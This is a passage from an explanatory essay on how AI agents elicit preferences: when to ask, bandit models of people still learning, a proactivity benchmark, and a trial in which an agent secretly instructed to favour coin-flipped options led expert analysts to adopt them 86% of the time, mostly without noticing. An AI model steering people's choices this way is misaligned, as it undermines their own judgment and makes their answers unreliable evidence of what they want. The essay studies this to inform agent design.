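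The agents recognised the right limit in all 91 successful searches and rejected the decoys in the other 276, so no agent mistakes distorted the comparison between the policies. But this also means that the study tested scheduling and not judgment. The policy decided when each agent should ask, and the agents didn't have to notice that anything was missing.

### Where the assumptions matter

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the system knows how likely the records are to hold the answer, how likely a search is to find it, and how often the person is available. When Wang, Liu and Wang gave the pairwise policy wrong values for one of these probabilities at a time, its average cost rose from 0.10% above the optimum to at most 0.74% above, although the worst single case reached 10.3%. When the system underestimated how often the person was available,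 pricing each task alone worked slightly better than the pairwise policy. The pairwise policy therefore tolerates moderate errors in these probabilities fairly well, but the tests didn't cover errors in the four costs, which are at least as hard to estimate.

A developer is also more likely to check in, answer five questions in a row and leave again than to answer one question per period at random times. The order of the questions then matters less than having them all ready when the developer arrives. Grouping them might also reduce the penalty for notifying the person, which the model applies to each question separately.

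Finally, agents in the model never act on a guess and can always tell which work is independent of the answer, so a late answer only delays them. Gulati and colleagues' agents often didn't recognize that their work depended on the missing detail. An agent waiting for an answer may start building a JSON export, thinking this is progress, when the user wants CSV. The model doesn't account for the work the agent will then have to throw away.

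## Whether the person really has the answer

Even a good, well-timed question helps only if the person can answer it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that only the user can settle questions of preference or intent. But the user may not have decided yet. All four views of how an agent should proceed assume that the person already has a complete goal and can convey it.

Suppose an agent asks four travellers whether they would accept a layover. The first has to be at a wedding by noon and says no at once. The second would reject some itineraries if they saw them, but can't say how long a wait is too long. The third has never flown so far and doesn't know how much a six-hour wait in an airport would bother them. The fourth says yes, but wants a direct flight after learning that a friend can meet them if they land early.

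The worker in the tool-fetching task is always like the first traveller. The standard assistance game suits both the first traveller and the second, who can show a preference without stating it, but not the other two.

### When the person learns by trying

Chan and colleagues modelled the third traveller's situation. They give the example of a robot that helps someone organise a desk. If the person keeps choosing one arrangement, the robot may conclude that they like it best, when they just haven't tried the others.

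The model builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A player chooses repeatedly among N options, called arms, each of which pays a random reward with an unknown average. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person requests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards they brought.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one, based on past requests and pulls.
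3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

The two try to minimise their regret, which is the reward they lose by not always pulling the best arm:

regret = Σ_t (μ* − μ(a_t))

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) is that of the arm pulled in round t. At first neither partner knows which arm is best. The person gets direct evidence about it, and the robot gets only the person's requests.

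A person who knows the best arm but occasionally requests the wrong one is easy to help. The robot can pull whichever arm they have requested most, and its expected regret will never exceed a fixed total. If two arms differ by 0.2 in average reward and the person requests the better one 80% of the time, that total is at most 1 point. A robot that obeyed each request would lose 0.04 points per round on average. No robot can guarantee a fixed limit for a person who is still learning, because even a player who sees every reward has regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

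The robot can still help successfully under a mild condition. If the person requests the arm with the best results so far more often than any other, the robot can use a strategy that brings the average regret per round towards zero. It usually pulls the arm that the person has requested most, but at longer and longer intervals it makes the person try every arm again.

These extra trials help keep the person and the robot from settling on the worse arm. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. If the second arm, which is better on average, gives 0 the first time, a person who always requests the arm with the best results so far will never request it again. A robot that chooses the most requested arm will treat each repeated request as more evidence that the person prefers the worse one. Chan and colleagues proved that such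 a person and robot can get stuck permanently.

### Why a better learner can be harder to help

A person who learns well alone isn't always easier to help than one who learns badly. "Win-stay, lose-shift" is a crude way to learn, in which the person requests the same arm again if it gave a reward and otherwise picks another at random. Alone, they never stop wasting pulls, because they leave even the best arm whenever it gives no reward. But the robot can tell from each request whether the last pull gave a reward. It then knows as much as the person and can follow the best possible strategy on their behalf. More careful learners weigh many past results, so they may request the same arm whether or not the last pull gave a reward, and the robot learns less from each request.

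Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people in 50-round games with four arms. The table shows how much total reward changed when a trained robot helped.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model of the person | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Nearly always requests the best arm so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
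| Favours arms that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Requests each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the robot's help, the win-stay, lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5. The near-optimal learner had a regret of 3.2 alone and about 3.9 with the robot. The increase reflects imperfect training, since a robot can avoid doing harm by obeying every request. Still, the weaker learner did slightly better than the near-optimal one when both had help.

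The right-hand column matters more for designers. Mistaking a learner for someone who knows what they want made the result worse in four of the five cases.

There is also a minimum amount that the person must communicate. For the robot to pull a wrong arm with probability at most f, the person's requests must carry at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. With 16 arms and a 10% error rate, this is 2.6 bits. Across 12 variants of the simulated learners, those whose first five rounds of requests were more informative had lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82).

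In another version, the robot chose each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. It learned to first try the arms evenly, so the person could find out what each was like. It then let the person choose for a while, and finally kept pulling the arm they seemed to prefer.

No real people took part, and a robot trained to help a person who learns in one way sometimes did harm when the person learned in another. The model also leaves out language. The robot would have much less to infer if the person could say "I haven't tried the others yet."

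### Wishes that come out late

Some people know what they want but mention it only when a draft lacks it. *π-BENCH* (May 2026) tests how agents handle this over long stretches of work. A language model plays five users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each works through 20 sessions with the agent in a shared set of files, for a total of 100 tasks. Every task begins with an incomplete request and has a list of hidden intents, such as a file-naming convention that the user settled in an earlier session.

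Each hidden intent ends up with one of three labels. It is "completed" if the agent satisfies it without the user stating it, "inferred" if the agent asks a focused question and the user answers, and "provided" if the agent does neither and the user has to bring it up. The main score is

proactivity = (completed + inferred) / all hidden intents

A separate completeness score gives the share of items on a checklist that the agent's work satisfies.

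| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.3% | 57.8% |

The two scores can differ widely. In the researcher's tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 satisfied 66.9% of the checklist but addressed only 29.0% of the hidden intents on its own initiative. It could still do well on the checklist because the simulated user eventually supplies anything the agent misses.

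Proactivity depends on who raises each point, so it reflects a burden on the user that the number of turns does not. Suppose two conversations each take four turns to bring out four hidden intents. In the first, the agent asks about all four, so its proactivity is 100%. In the second, its proactivity is 0% because the user has to inspect the draft, work out what is missing and point out each omission.

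The score doesn't count the person's effort in answering, so an agent that asks four questions gets the same credit as one that remembers all four answers from last week and asks nothing.

The designers also fixed the hidden intents before each session began. The intents emerge only in that the agent learns of them late, so the benchmark tests how well an agent helps people who know what they want but haven't said it, and doesn't cover people who are still deciding.

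### When the agent supplies the preference

An undecided person may adopt the agent's view. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic tested how often experts do this. They recruited 50 professional analysts trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board had to decide whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it. The service was worth extending if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but the board hadn't said how to measure productivity.

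The analysts had to settle that point and three others, each with two defensible options that could change the result. Without their knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. Its hidden instructions were to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

The options below come from Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), and the percentages come from Obozrevatel's Russian-language news report, *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

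| Decision | Options | Analysts who took the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels adjusted for differences between farms | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

The average was 86%. It would have been about 50% if the agent had had no influence, because the coin flips were unrelated to the analysts' own opinions.

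Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to override. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who did have a view changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. Experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

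Asking the analysts about the agent's influence would not have revealed it. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People also miss such influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, though the estate agents largely denied being influenced.

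The agent's side on the final recommendation had a smaller effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. The main registered analysis found no statistically significant effect. However, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This result was exploratory, but it suggests that an agent can steer the outcome through choices that look like technical details.

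The trial has several limits. It used one task with invented data, and the analysts were new to farming. Almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Most importantly, they told the agent to argue for one side, so its influence may be weaker in everyday use. An agent without such instructions isn't neutral either. In a separate check, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so analysts who follow it would tend to make the same choices.

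TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian commentary, objects that following a sound argument isn't the same as giving up one's judgment. The objection is fair when either option is a reasonable way to do the job. The analysts with an agent also made far fewer serious errors than 11 others who chose to work without one, although Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* notes that those 11 had less experience. But the objection doesn't help an agent trying to find out what a person wants, because an answer that came from the agent isn't evidence of what the person wants.

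### What an influenced answer is worth

Suppose an agent thinks a traveller is equally likely to prefer a central hotel or a quiet one. It recommends the central one, gives its reasons and asks which to book. Let p be the probability that the traveller really prefers the recommended hotel, and s the probability that they accept whatever the agent recommends. Otherwise they answer according to their preference. By Bayes' rule,

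P(prefers it | accepts it) = p / [p + (1 − p) · s]

If s is 0, a person who accepts the central hotel certainly prefers it. If s is 0.72, acceptance raises the probability that they prefer it only from 50% to 58%. A value of 0.72 would produce the analysts' 86%, because the remaining 28% would agree with the agent half the time by chance. A refusal is still conclusive in this model, since nobody who preferred the central hotel would turn it down.

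If the right hotel is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0, asking a traveller who can't be swayed is worth 5 points. With s at 0.72, asking is worth only 1.4 points, less than the 1.5-point penalty for a question in the fetcher's example. An agent that assumes every answer is reliable would overestimate the benefit of asking and then be too confident in the reply.

These numbers would be far too pessimistic for the traveller with a wedding to attend, but they could be about right for one who has never thought about the question. The trial also tested recommendations backed by arguments, so it doesn't show that a neutral list of options has the same effect. But agents have many occasions to add a recommendation. In Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code, the agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches.

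A suggestion can also hide that the person has no answer. TecnoAndroid describes research from July 2026 by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When an AI offered them a deliberately wrong answer, people said "I don't know" much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Those questions had correct answers, unlike a choice of hotel. Still, an agent that starts with its own guess may get a confident reply from someone who would otherwise have said they hadn't decided.

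### Questions that help people make up their minds

Someone who has no preference yet needs help forming one, so an agent that avoided all influence would be little use to them. According to Semafor's *Jack Clark* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder made a similar case for clarifying questions at an Aspen Institute event that June, describing Claude's questions about users' prompts as "forcing a person to engage their brain more and claim some agency back". He added that future chatbots might withhold a response until users contribute their own ideas, though Anthropic has no plans for this. Semafor doubts that users want the extra friction.

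The evidence for Clark's view is mixed. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the result and overlooked more mistakes, so answering a question doesn't necessarily make people think harder. But the people Saracay and colleagues asked about sweaters wanted examples or explanations before they answered, which suggests that people can learn from a question if it comes with examples or explanations. The robot in the bandit model also did well by letting the person experience the options first.

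The agent will probably get a more useful answer if it asks about something the person knows. A first-time buyer of hiking boots asked to choose between two lug depths can only guess or accept the default. If the agent instead asks whether they will be walking on wet rock or gravel paths, they can answer based on their plans. The agent can then explain what that means for the sole.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest two other remedies. The agent could ask for the person's view before giving its own, or present the best argument for each option. Both make sense given how often their agent spoke first, but they are still proposals. Asking first also achieves little if the person has no view.

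### Adapting to each kind of person

The agent usually can't tell in advance which kind of person it is dealing with. A neutral opening question, such as "How do you feel about layovers?", is an easy way to find out. A quick, specific reply suggests the person knows. "I'd have to see the options" suggests they know but can't put it into words, and "it depends" suggests they haven't decided. None of these studies tested an agent that sorts people this way, so the advice below is an inference from their results.

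| The person | What the agent should do | How far to trust the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knows and can say | Ask briefly and act on the reply | Almost completely |
| Knows but can't put it into words | Show contrasting examples or a draft and learn from the reaction | As a direction, not an exact limit |
| Hasn't decided | Explain what the choice affects, argue both sides and offer a trial | Provisionally, especially if the person accepted a recommendation |
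| Changes their mind | Note when they stated each wish and check again before committing | Less as time passes |

Examples and arguments would only waste the first kind of person's attention. It helps to ask the second kind for something they can see or do, like the error messages in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study.

When the person is undecided, the agent should put off any step that is hard to undo and make it easy to try the options. It could hold two refundable fares overnight, or write the first page of a report in two styles. If the choice can't wait, the agent should say that the person hasn't made it yet instead of treating a lukewarm "fine" as a decision.

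When wishes change, old answers lose their value at a rate that the agent can estimate. Suppose that there are two options, the person's first answer was correct, and they have a 2% chance of switching at each step. After n steps, the probability that the answer still holds is

1/2 + 1/2 · (0.96)^n

In the fetcher's example, asking was worthwhile whenever the leading option had a probability below 85%. Here the probability falls below 85% after nine steps, so an agent about to act on an answer older than that should confirm it first.

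A person's requests can change because their tastes have changed or because they have learned more. In the bandit model, their tastes stay the same and their requests change because they learn more. Either way, the agent should give the latest request more weight. But if the person was only experimenting, the agent shouldn't store their early choices as preferences and apply them to the next trip.
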